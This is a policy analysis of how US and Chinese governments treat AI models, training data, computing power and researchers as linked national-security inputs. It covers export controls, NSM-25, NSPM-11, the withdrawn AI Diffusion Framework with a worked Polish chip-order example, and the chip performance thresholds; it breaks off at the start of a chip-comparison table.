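# How governments frame AI models, training data, computing power and researcher mobility as linked security problems

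## The four inputs and the laws that reach them

The governments of the United States and China increasingly treat the inputs to advanced artificial intelligence as matters of national security. Four inputs draw most of the attention: trained models, training data, computing power ("compute"), and the people who know how to do the work. Washington restricts the sale of AI chips to China, Beijing restricts the export of data and some technology, and both governments watch where researchers go. Each of these policies has its own legal basis and often its own agency. A newer idea is that the policies belong together, because a state that loses control of one input may lose the benefit of guarding the rest. Officials, companies and scholars disagree about that idea, and much of the disagreement is about how the inputs differ.

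### Making a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. People design the model's structure and a training procedure, and chips run that procedure on data to set the weights. In the main stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, called a token, and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and feedback, so that it follows instructions rather than merely continuing a text. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

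Trinity Large, which the San Francisco company Arcee AI released in early 2026, is a convenient example because its makers published most of the numbers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports that pretraining took 33 days and puts the price at about $20 million, for a company of 30 people that had raised just under $50 million in all. The run used roughly 1.6 million chip-hours. At $20 million, that would be more than $12 per chip-hour, which is high for rented hardware, so the sum probably also covers other work, such as smaller trial models, data preparation and salaries.

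Much of the project's training data was synthetic. DatologyAI, a partner firm, generated over 8 trillion tokens of text, most of it by having software rewrite good web pages, for instance as questions and answers. Computing power can therefore be used to produce training data. VentureBeat distinguishes this rewriting from synthetic data that teaches a small model to talk like a larger one. The latter is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is a significant issue in the dispute between Washington and Beijing.

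The human contribution is easiest to see where something went wrong. Trinity Large is a "mixture of experts": for each token, a router picks only 4 of 256 specialised sub-networks, or experts, which saves computation. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the rest learn nothing. The usual remedy moves each expert's score up or down by a fixed amount at every step, so the score overshoots and never settles. When early runs proved unstable, the engineers replaced the fixed adjustment with one that shrinks as the load evens out, and smoothed it over successive steps. They published the equations, so any competitor can copy them. They also searched through nightly builds of their training software, halving the range each time, until they found one that worked properly with new chips. Knowing that such a search is necessary, and how to do it quickly, is the sort of skill that spreads mostly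 when people change jobs.

Arcee then put the weights of Trinity Large online under a permissive licence, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, run it on suitable hardware and adjust the weights with more data, which is called fine-tuning (Mint, *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*). The strongest American models are closed, meaning that they stay on their developers' servers and customers send them requests over the internet.

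Trinity Large is also small beside a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took $490 million and 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Arcee's chips are about twice as fast as the H100, so Grok 4 took roughly 75 times as much compute as Trinity Large. A government that wants to slow a rival at the frontier is dealing with projects the size of Grok 4, but one that wants to stop any capable model from spreading has to worry about projects the size of Trinity Large, with thirty people and $20 million.

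### From three inputs to four

Policy writers commonly divide AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, named this division the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He wrote that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." A primer for policymakers from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, also uses the term, but lists microchips in place of computing power.

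The triad leaves out the people who write the algorithms, choose the data and keep the chips running. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress created in 2018, included them. Its *AI in Context* describes AI as a stack of connected elements and calls talent "the most essential requirement" because it drives the creation and management of all the others. There is also a legal reason to include people, since a state can refuse a visa to someone who understands an algorithm even though a border officer cannot inspect the algorithm itself.

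Models replace algorithms in the list of four inputs for a similar reason. An algorithm, such as Arcee's load-balancing rule, is an idea and often a published one, whereas a trained model is a file that somebody owns and a government can regulate. A model is a product of the other three inputs, but it becomes an input itself when a company builds services on it or a developer uses it to write training data for the next model.

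### How the inputs differ

| Input | Physical or copyable | Suppliers | How easily counted | Can a state block it at a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Copyable: a file of weights | A few developers at the frontier, many more behind it | Releases are easy to count, copies almost impossible | Hardly, once the file is out. The developer of a closed model can still turn away foreign customers |
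| Training data | Copyable | Very many: websites, publishers, firms, public bodies, and models that generate text | Poorly: developers seldom list their sources | Not for the public web. Partly, for data that one company or agency holds |
| Compute | Physical, though users can rent it from a distance | Very few | Fairly well | Yes for shipments, with leaks from smuggling. Not for remote use |
| Skilled people | Physical, but what they know is copyable | Universities and firms in many countries | Heads easily, skill poorly | Yes for the person. Not for what the person publishes or sends |

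Compute stands out in almost every column, and its supply is unusually concentrated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) traces nearly all leading-edge AI chips to TSMC's factories, which are mostly in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips supplied over 66 per cent of the capacity in use.

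Even so, the count is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Huawei, which US controls cut off from TSMC, has built a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

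Weights, by contrast, are easy to copy. At two bytes for each number, a common format, Trinity Large would take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Data is also easy to copy, and outsiders often cannot tell what data a developer used. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained the two versions of its V4 model on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. It does not name the datasets or their licences, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out.

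Because of these differences, some strategists recommend protecting each input in a different way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to the fissile material in a nuclear weapon, which states can track and keep from terrorists and small hostile states. They recommend protecting model weights with the methods used for other secrets, and making immigration easier for scientists. Neither Schmidt nor Wang was disinterested, since Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and services to the US military. Their distinction between chips and weights is still sound, because customs officers can find a crate of chips but have little chance of finding a file of model weights.

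### The legal tools

Most of the laws governments apply to these four inputs come from older efforts to control weapons, protect personal data or police immigration, and few were written with AI in mind.

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreigners. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a note in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes three parallel US systems. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department covers "dual-use" products, meaning civilian ones with military or similar applications. AI falls mostly under Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter looks up the product on BIS's Commerce Control List and checks whether a sale to the destination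 needs a licence. Products that are not on the list can still need one if the buyer or intended use raises concern. In April 2025, for example, the US government extended its controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then partly loosened them later that year.

The 2018 act also requires regulators, before they control an emerging technology, to consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits and that many controls on software would bring none. This would explain why BIS had concentrated on chips and controlled only a narrow range of closed models. Cremean's assessment predates a June 2026 US order on the models of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

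China has a comparable list of restricted technologies. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing for a sale of TikTok, China's commerce ministry added personalized content recommendation software to the list. This gave Beijing a say over whether TikTok's central technology could go to an American buyer.

Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. In January 2020 BIS began to require licences for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. An American firm then needed a licence to let a Chinese engineer in its California office work on that source code, just as it would to send the code to Shanghai. Published research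 generally falls outside the rule, so a university seminar on the same methods would not need a licence.

Other controls depend on who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. After BIS added Huawei in May 2019, American suppliers could not sell it even ordinary components without a licence. The foreign direct product rule can extend this requirement to goods made abroad with American technology, and it came to include chips made at a plant in Taiwan.

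Data-transfer rules depend on the type and amount of data and on who receives it. A state may ban a transfer, or require a security review or specific contract terms. In China, a company must pass an assessment by the internet regulator before sending "important data" abroad. This category covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

Investment screening covers cases where a foreign buyer gets technology or data by buying the company that holds it. In the United States an interagency committee, CFIUS, reviews such purchases and can recommend that the president block or undo them. The Chinese firm Kunlun sold the dating app Grindr in 2020 because CFIUS objected to its ownership, reportedly over the intimate details the app held about its American users. Since January 2025 Treasury rules have also restricted some American investment in Chinese AI companies.

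States control the movement of researchers directly through entry visas and exit permission. A US presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's programme for turning civilian technology to military use. Chinese law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they judge that the departure may endanger national security or interests, and many state employees must ask their employer before they travel. A scientist at a state laboratory who hopes to attend a conference in Canada may need that approval well before applying for a Canadian visa.

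### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations call the step that brings such tools into play securitisation. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, defines it as the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Somebody with standing, typically a political leader or an official, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. If the audience, which may be a legislature, the public or allied governments, accepts the declaration, the speaker gains permission to act outside the normal rules of politics, for example through secrecy, emergency powers or limits on rights. If the audience does not accept it, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. The theory is about the effects of the declaration, so a government can securitise a real danger or an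 imaginary one.

In export control, the permission is partly written into statute. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual requirements to publish draft rules and take comments, and from most review under the general law on federal agencies. Cremean argues that courts also tend to uphold the agency's decisions. A company that suddenly loses its Chinese customers therefore has much less recourse than it would against a new environmental rule, for example.

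## The case for protecting all four together

BIS has so far used its wide powers mostly on chips. Many American security officials and their supporters think this is too narrow, because a rival needs only one unguarded input to catch up. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy enough chips may be able to rent them in another country, copy an American model, or hire somebody who helped to build one. These officials and their supporters see chips, models, data centres and staff as one system, and think that guarding only the chips has all the drawbacks of export controls but only part of the benefit.

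### The argument in steps

The argument is scattered over presidential memoranda, a commission's report and opinion articles, and few of its supporters set out every step. Assembled from those sources, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI gives a state military, intelligence and economic advantages, so a lead over rivals is worth protecting.
2. The lead depends on a few inputs, namely models, training data, compute and skilled people.
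3. A rival that is short of one input can partly make up for it with another. A stolen or distilled model, for example, saves it much of the computing and research that went into the original.
4. The rival chooses its route, and will take the easiest one.
5. A control on one input therefore loses much of its value if the others are unprotected.
6. The government should therefore protect all the inputs together, under one plan that covers the agencies and companies involved.

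The claim that the rival chooses its route is older than AI. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* describes the country that is behind as having the initiative. That country can choose among hacking, front companies and agents inside firms, while the leader must constantly defend its intellectual property, people and facilities. For the same reason, the study treats export controls as a way to delay a rival rather than a permanent solution.

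The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article on a national security news site, applies this reasoning to AI models that companies use internally but have not yet released. Chinese developers who stole one could distil its abilities into smaller, cheaper models and so get round the chip controls. Employees are another possible route for theft, and the article mentions a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

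The case for protecting all four inputs together rests mostly on the claim that a rival can make up a shortage of one with more of another. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes AI systems as "only as strong as their weakest input", since chips are useless without electricity and a powered data centre is useless without data or people. That description can support a different conclusion. If no input could replace another, a government could stop a rival by withholding any one of them, without restricting the others.

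Some supporters of protecting all four argue both that compute matters most and that laboratories short of chips can partly make up for the shortage in other ways. Both claims are true to some degree. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls compute the most important ingredient and the others "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It also argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones, despite a shortage of chips, through talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation. It adds that distillation needs a minimum of compute, so tighter chip controls would hamper it. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models and would gain if the government stopped Chinese competitors from copying them or obtaining chips.

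The last step of the argument also does not follow from the one before it. Even if an unguarded input weakens the other controls, the government may be unable to guard it, or guarding it may not be worthwhile. Supporters judge this differently for different inputs, particularly for people. Anthropic asks for action on smuggling, foreign data centres, chip-making machines and distillation, but not for limits on researchers, and it hopes that the best scientists will keep moving to wherever the frontier is. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, goes further. Its report on slowing China's technological advance pairs export controls with limits on Chinese nationals in postdoctoral posts at American universities and federally funded laboratories.

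### From the 2021 commission to NSM-25

Official documents first listed the inputs together as things the United States had to be good at. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the chairmen told Congress that whoever won the AI competition "in computing, data, and talent" would be in a position to win a much larger competition. Eric Schmidt led the commission. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies sell computing services to the US government.

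*Technology Protection*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report of March 2021, covers export controls, investment screening, research security and visas together, although different departments run them. The commissioners saw all four as responses to a single Chinese campaign that used evasion of export controls, business deals, espionage, recruitment of scientists and manipulated research partnerships. They put the cost of the theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year, citing a senior US counterintelligence official. That estimate covers all American technology, so it gives little idea of the losses in AI.

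In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the detailed plan that accompanied the report, the commissioners asked the president to commit to "integrated and mutually reinforcing" strategies for promoting and protecting technology, but they recommended a different tool for each input. They thought export controls on AI algorithms would probably fail, because algorithms were already widely available, and recommended controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines instead. They also recommended that investors from China and Russia be required to report stakes in sensitive American firms, and that consular officers look more closely at advanced students and researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence institutions.

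They also warned that too much protection would stifle American innovation, though too little would give competitors access to sensitive technology. They opposed cutting most research ties with China, noting that 85 to 90 per cent of Chinese students who take doctorates at American universities stay in the United States afterwards.

The blueprint contains the phrase "only as strong as their weakest link", but the link it refers to is an allied country. The commissioners meant that a control on a product made in several countries will fail if one of them keeps selling it. The later argument about inputs has the same form, with a neglected input as the weak link.

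On 24 October 2024, President Biden turned much of this into instructions for federal agencies in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. The memorandum does not by itself bind companies. Biden wrote that foreign states had used collaborations, investment, insiders and hacking to obtain American research. He gave the intelligence agencies 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise each.

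NSM-25 also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for things that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a powerful AI system, such as model weights. Biden told CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to such artifacts, to training techniques or to advances in hardware. A single review of a company's sale could therefore cover its models, its chips and its engineers' knowledge.

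NSM-25 listed insiders among the threats, but Biden's plan for protecting the supply of skilled people was largely to attract more of them. He declared it a national security priority to help noncitizens with AI skills enter and work in the United States. He also told officials to look for ways to speed up their visas and narrow the criteria that send an application to a slower security review.

### NSPM-11 and the order of 2 June 2026

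President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 and issued NSPM-11 in its place. Most of the new memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Its clearest case for linkage is one paragraph, section 4(c).

In that paragraph Trump gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with companies to secure the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The help could include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, assisting with personnel vetting, and improving the physical and digital security of data centres. The paragraph thus covers models, people and compute in three sentences, as parts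 of one job for one group of officials. Distillation was a recent concern. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House had accused China in April of using distillation to copy American models on an "industrial scale".

The definitions at the end of NSPM-11 are narrower. Section 6(d) sets out the layers of the "AI technology stack":

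- hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, data-centre storage and cloud services;
- data pipelines and labelling systems;
- AI models and systems;
- security measures for those models and systems;
- applications.

This list leaves out people. Section 6(c) defines "AI security" as protection across that stack, so on a literal reading, vetting an engineer falls under section 4(c) but not under "AI security". In 2021, by contrast, NSCAI put talent first in its own stack. One possible reason for the change is that the Trump administration also uses "stack" for the package of American AI that it wants to sell abroad, which can include chips and models but not staff.

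Elsewhere, NSPM-11 treats people as workers the government needs. Trump told agencies to use special pay and hiring powers, and ordered the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. The published text does not mention attracting foreign researchers, so by rescinding NSM-25, Trump also removed Biden's statement that their arrival was a security priority. Both memoranda treat American AI as needing protection against foreign theft, but NSM-25 combined vetting people with recruiting them from abroad, while NSPM-11 kept only the vetting.

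Three days earlier Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It also told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In return, the government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, so that the models do not leak through its own staff.

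Under section 3(c) of the order, the scheme cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence to develop or release a model. That limit applies only to the scheme and does not change export-control law. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the partnerships in NSPM-11 are also voluntary. Trump's officials accept that the inputs belong together, but in these two documents they mostly offer companies help. Neither document requires developers to vet their staff or harden their data centres.

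### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The most complete attempt to join the inputs in binding law came earlier, in the last week of the Biden administration. On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an "interim final rule", which took effect at once while the agency still collected comments. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said that it wanted to give industry a predictable three-year plan while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and the largest groups of chips.

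Earlier rules had restricted exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries. The new rule required a licence to export them anywhere and sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Almost free of restriction once the buyer signs a certificate | No individual licence needed, subject to rules on secure storage |
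| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, India and Brazil | Licence likely, up to a quota | Licence normally refused |
| Restricted | China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The last column shows control number 4E091, which BIS created as the first licence requirement for the weights of closed AI models in general. BIS applied it to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about the scale of a recent frontier run. Because most large data centres use American-designed chips, BIS extended the control to weights that a foreign company produced abroad on such chips.

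BIS left out open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's summary, attributes the exclusion of open models to their smaller computational size. Oddly, a company still needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send a closed model above the threshold to a single customer in Brazil, but it could have published the same weights for everyone, including customers in China, without one.

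The chip quotas and the weights control were meant to support each other, since a country that could not train a frontier model might otherwise obtain a finished one. Many of the conditions that BIS attached to data centres had the same purpose. Trusted status would free an operator from applying for a licence for each order. In return, the operator had to meet standards on ownership, networks, buildings and personnel, and needed permission to train a model above the 4E091 threshold outside the favoured countries.

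The framework still did not fully cover all four inputs. It required no licence for training data. It was also partly lenient on people, because the weights control did not apply to permanent employees of companies based in favoured countries, whatever the employee's nationality. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with weights that it could not have sent to a Polish bank.

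### An order from Poland

Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre near Warsaw in summer 2025, and BIS had enforced the framework. Poland belongs to NATO and the European Union, but the framework put it in the middle group.

BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The government equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, or roughly 15,800 TPP each. At that rate, the Polish order would come to about 316 million TPP.

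A simplified exception let small buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year after signing a certificate, but the Polish order was almost twelve times that limit. The company would have had two other ways to get its chips.

The first was an ordinary licence. The American exporter would send BIS the purchase order and the TPP total, and BIS would presume in favour of approval while Poland remained within its national quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 chips. This order would use 40 per cent of the quota. A second company could place an order of the same size, but a third such order would exceed the quota, and BIS's policy would then be to refuse it. The Polish government could try to raise the quota to as much as double by giving Washington formal assurances.

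The other way was to become a "national validated end user". The company would then have its own quota, separate from Poland's, of about 80,000 chips in the third quarter of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS set these figures one generation behind what it thought a developer needed to train the most advanced models. In return for the larger quota, the company would have had to:

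- show that it had no ties to the Chinese military and did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese suppliers, and disclose Chinese shareholdings;
- meet the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, with an outside assessor confirming it every year;
- build its server halls without windows, and keep either a guard patrol or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes;
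- report its chips and customers to BIS twice a year, and be able to prove that the chips were still in Poland, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

Even then, the company would face limits on how it used the chips. It could rent them out for running AI services, and it could fine-tune a frontier model if this took no more than a quarter of the computing used in the original training. It would need authorisation from BIS to train such a model from scratch or to store the weights of one in its own building. An American cloud company with trusted status could have stored the weights in a data centre nearby, because the rule depended on where the owner was based. It could also have put up to 7 per cent of its total AI computing power in Poland.

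A government that accepts the case for protecting all four together can defend each of these conditions, since each closes a route by which chips or weights might reach China. Together, the conditions would also have made it much easier for an American company than for a Polish one to offer frontier AI in Warsaw.

### What BIS withdrew in May 2025, and what remains

No Polish company ever had to go through this, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the licensing requirements, that it would rescind the framework. It told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The Trump administration wanted American companies to sell more AI abroad, and quotas on friendly countries would have limited those sales.

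The announcement did not by itself repeal the rule. BIS said it would complete the rescission with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The journal's record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still describes an interim final rule in effect from 13 January 2025, alongside a regulatory agenda entry entitled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". AGORA calls the rule defunct, which is fair in practice, but without a published notice its text remains in the regulations and exporters depend on BIS continuing not to enforce it.

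The withdrawal removed the worldwide licence, the quotas, the conditions for trusted data centres and the control on closed weights. It did not affect the older chip controls on China and other restricted countries, which BIS had built up from 2022 to 2024 under separate rules. The Cipher Brief's article recommended that the new administration consider working with industry on security requirements like the framework's for models that companies store or train overseas.

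### Allies and enforcement

Critics at the time objected mainly that the rule burdened friendly countries and that BIS could not enforce it. Morrison Foerster reports that chip and AI executives told the government the rule would hold back development, and that European officials feared losing access to chips they needed. The executives were defending their own sales, but the list of favoured countries supports the complaint about friendly countries. It included only 13 of NATO's 32 members and ten of the European Union's 27. Washington was asking most of its treaty allies to accept a limit on their computing power because it feared what China might do with such power.

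Doubts about enforcement predated the rule. In 2021 NSCAI found that the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments lacked the technical and analytical staff to enforce controls of this kind. Commerce had not then listed any "emerging" technologies under the 2018 export-control act, more than two years after Congress told it to. In December 2022 a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that BIS needed more money and people for its existing work, according to Axios (2022). The framework would have added national quotas, company quotas and site inspections in much of the world, while smugglers were already getting large numbers of chips into China.

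Defenders could reply that the policy had wide support. Clifford Chance (2025), another law firm, thought the framework appeared to have backing in both parties, and noted that Biden's officials said they had consulted the incoming administration. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would still motivate Trump's officials. The Trump administration dropped the rule within four months but kept the concerns, as NSPM-11 shows.

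The reply on enforcement was that companies would do much of the work. Trusted operators had to count their own chips, pay for outside audits and open their records to BIS, and they could lose their status if they broke the terms. This is a reasonable answer for a large data centre with a reputation and a long-term need for chips, but a much weaker one for smugglers. Under the exception for small buyers, a company could receive about 1,700 chips a year after certifying its identity and that it was within the limit. BIS counted purchases by ultimate owner to prevent abuse, but someone would have had to identify that owner. A hundred front companies with well-hidden owners could have collected about 170,000 chips a year.

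Defenders of the rule could point out that the quotas for allies in the middle group were large. Few companies in the group were likely to want 320,000 advanced chips by 2027, and small buyers needed no licence. But the rule would still have treated a Polish cloud company worse than its German competitor in the same European market. BIS could have fixed this by moving Poland and similar countries into the favoured group, though chips could then have been diverted to China from each of those countries without a licence application to alert BIS.

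## The case for controlling computing power and leaving the rest open

The Framework for AI Diffusion combined limits on chips with a licence for closed model weights. Many researchers who favour strict chip controls would keep the chip limits and drop the licence for weights. They think compute is the one input that a government can control well, so they want the government to concentrate on chips, welcome foreign researchers and leave most research public. Like the supporters of protecting all four inputs, they want to preserve the American lead. But they argue that a chip licence mostly burdens the foreign buyer and the firm selling to it, while limits on papers or hiring also burden the laboratories that the government wants to help.

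### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest technical argument. It is mainly about regulating dangerous AI rather than rivalry with China. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models and benefits when competitors struggle to get chips. The paper names four properties that make compute a good target for regulation.

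Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, and satellites can photograph buildings of that size. But a photograph does not show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres mainly run ordinary software.

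Compute is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep other people from using it, for example by disconnecting a customer from a chip. Only one customer can use a chip at a time. Nobody can recall a paper or a file once someone has downloaded it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

The third property is that officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is. They have no comparable measure of researchers' skill. Citation counts, for example, vary by field and favour older researchers.

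Finally, few firms make the chips, and new ones cannot enter the market quickly. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer who loses access to the existing suppliers cannot soon find another.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
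| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the one in the bottom right corner supports the opposing case. If only a few firms can make a frontier model, a government could also supervise those firms. Sastry and colleagues point out that running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new frontier models, but they do little to limit the use of a model whose weights are already public. They are also weak against small specialised models, including military ones, and become less effective as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

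### Researchers and open research

Sastry and colleagues accept that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government can control talent. They also mention a worry that rules against sharing information would mostly restrict law-abiding people, while foreign rivals carried on as before.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants both tighter chip controls and more foreign scientists. In 2025 it sent the White House six priorities for an AI Action Plan, including better enforcement of export controls and attracting "superstar AI talent". Its researchers have also pressed the Labor Department to update its Schedule A list of occupations. An employer who sponsors a foreign worker for permanent residence must normally advertise the job and show that no qualified American is available. Employers can skip this step for occupations on Schedule A, but the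 list consists mainly of nurses and physical therapists and has changed little since 1991. Adding AI engineers would let a laboratory hire a foreign specialist permanently with much less delay.

In 2021 NSCAI, the commission that Eric Schmidt led, went further and asked Congress to give permanent residence to every foreigner who earns a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university.

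A researcher can work in only one place at a time, so recruiting one usually deprives a competitor of that person's work. Chip controls may make recruiting easier. In Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (2026), an investor in Shanghai warns that China's best engineers could leave for places with more computing power if their employers cannot get chips. This is one investor's opinion, but it is plausible because experts in training large models need computing power to do their work.

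IFP would leave most models open too. It recommends prizes for American open-source developers and free hosting for their models on a federal research computing service. It concedes that users switch easily between open models, and that open datasets also help foreign developers.

IFP makes some exceptions to openness. It wants developers to protect models with strong offensive abilities in cybersecurity or biology. It would also tie federal help for the largest data centres to strict security standards and have the government help screen their staff. If most frontier models turn out to have strong offensive abilities, IFP's policy on models will come close to that of people who would guard every input, but the two sides would still disagree about visas and most published research.

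### How the US rules measure a chip

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China. A chip needed a licence if it passed two tests. The first was speed, for which BIS later adopted the term total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes chips that do many low-precision calculations comparable with chips that do fewer high-precision ones. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS set the threshold at 4,800, just below the score of Nvidia's A100, which does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 × 16 = 4,992).

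The second test was how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must keep sending each other results. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle much of the time.

Nvidia's H100 met both tests, so it needed a licence. For the Chinese market, Nvidia designed the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100, but its link ran at only 400 gigabytes per second. It did not meet the second test, so Nvidia could sell it freely. Good engineers could work around the slow link, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

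BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and the H800's was more than three times that. BIS also began to measure performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not avoid the limit by combining many small chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needed a licence if its density was at least 1.6, and a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed one if its density was at least 3.2.

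Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It was 32 points below the first of these thresholds and about 0.3 below the second.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
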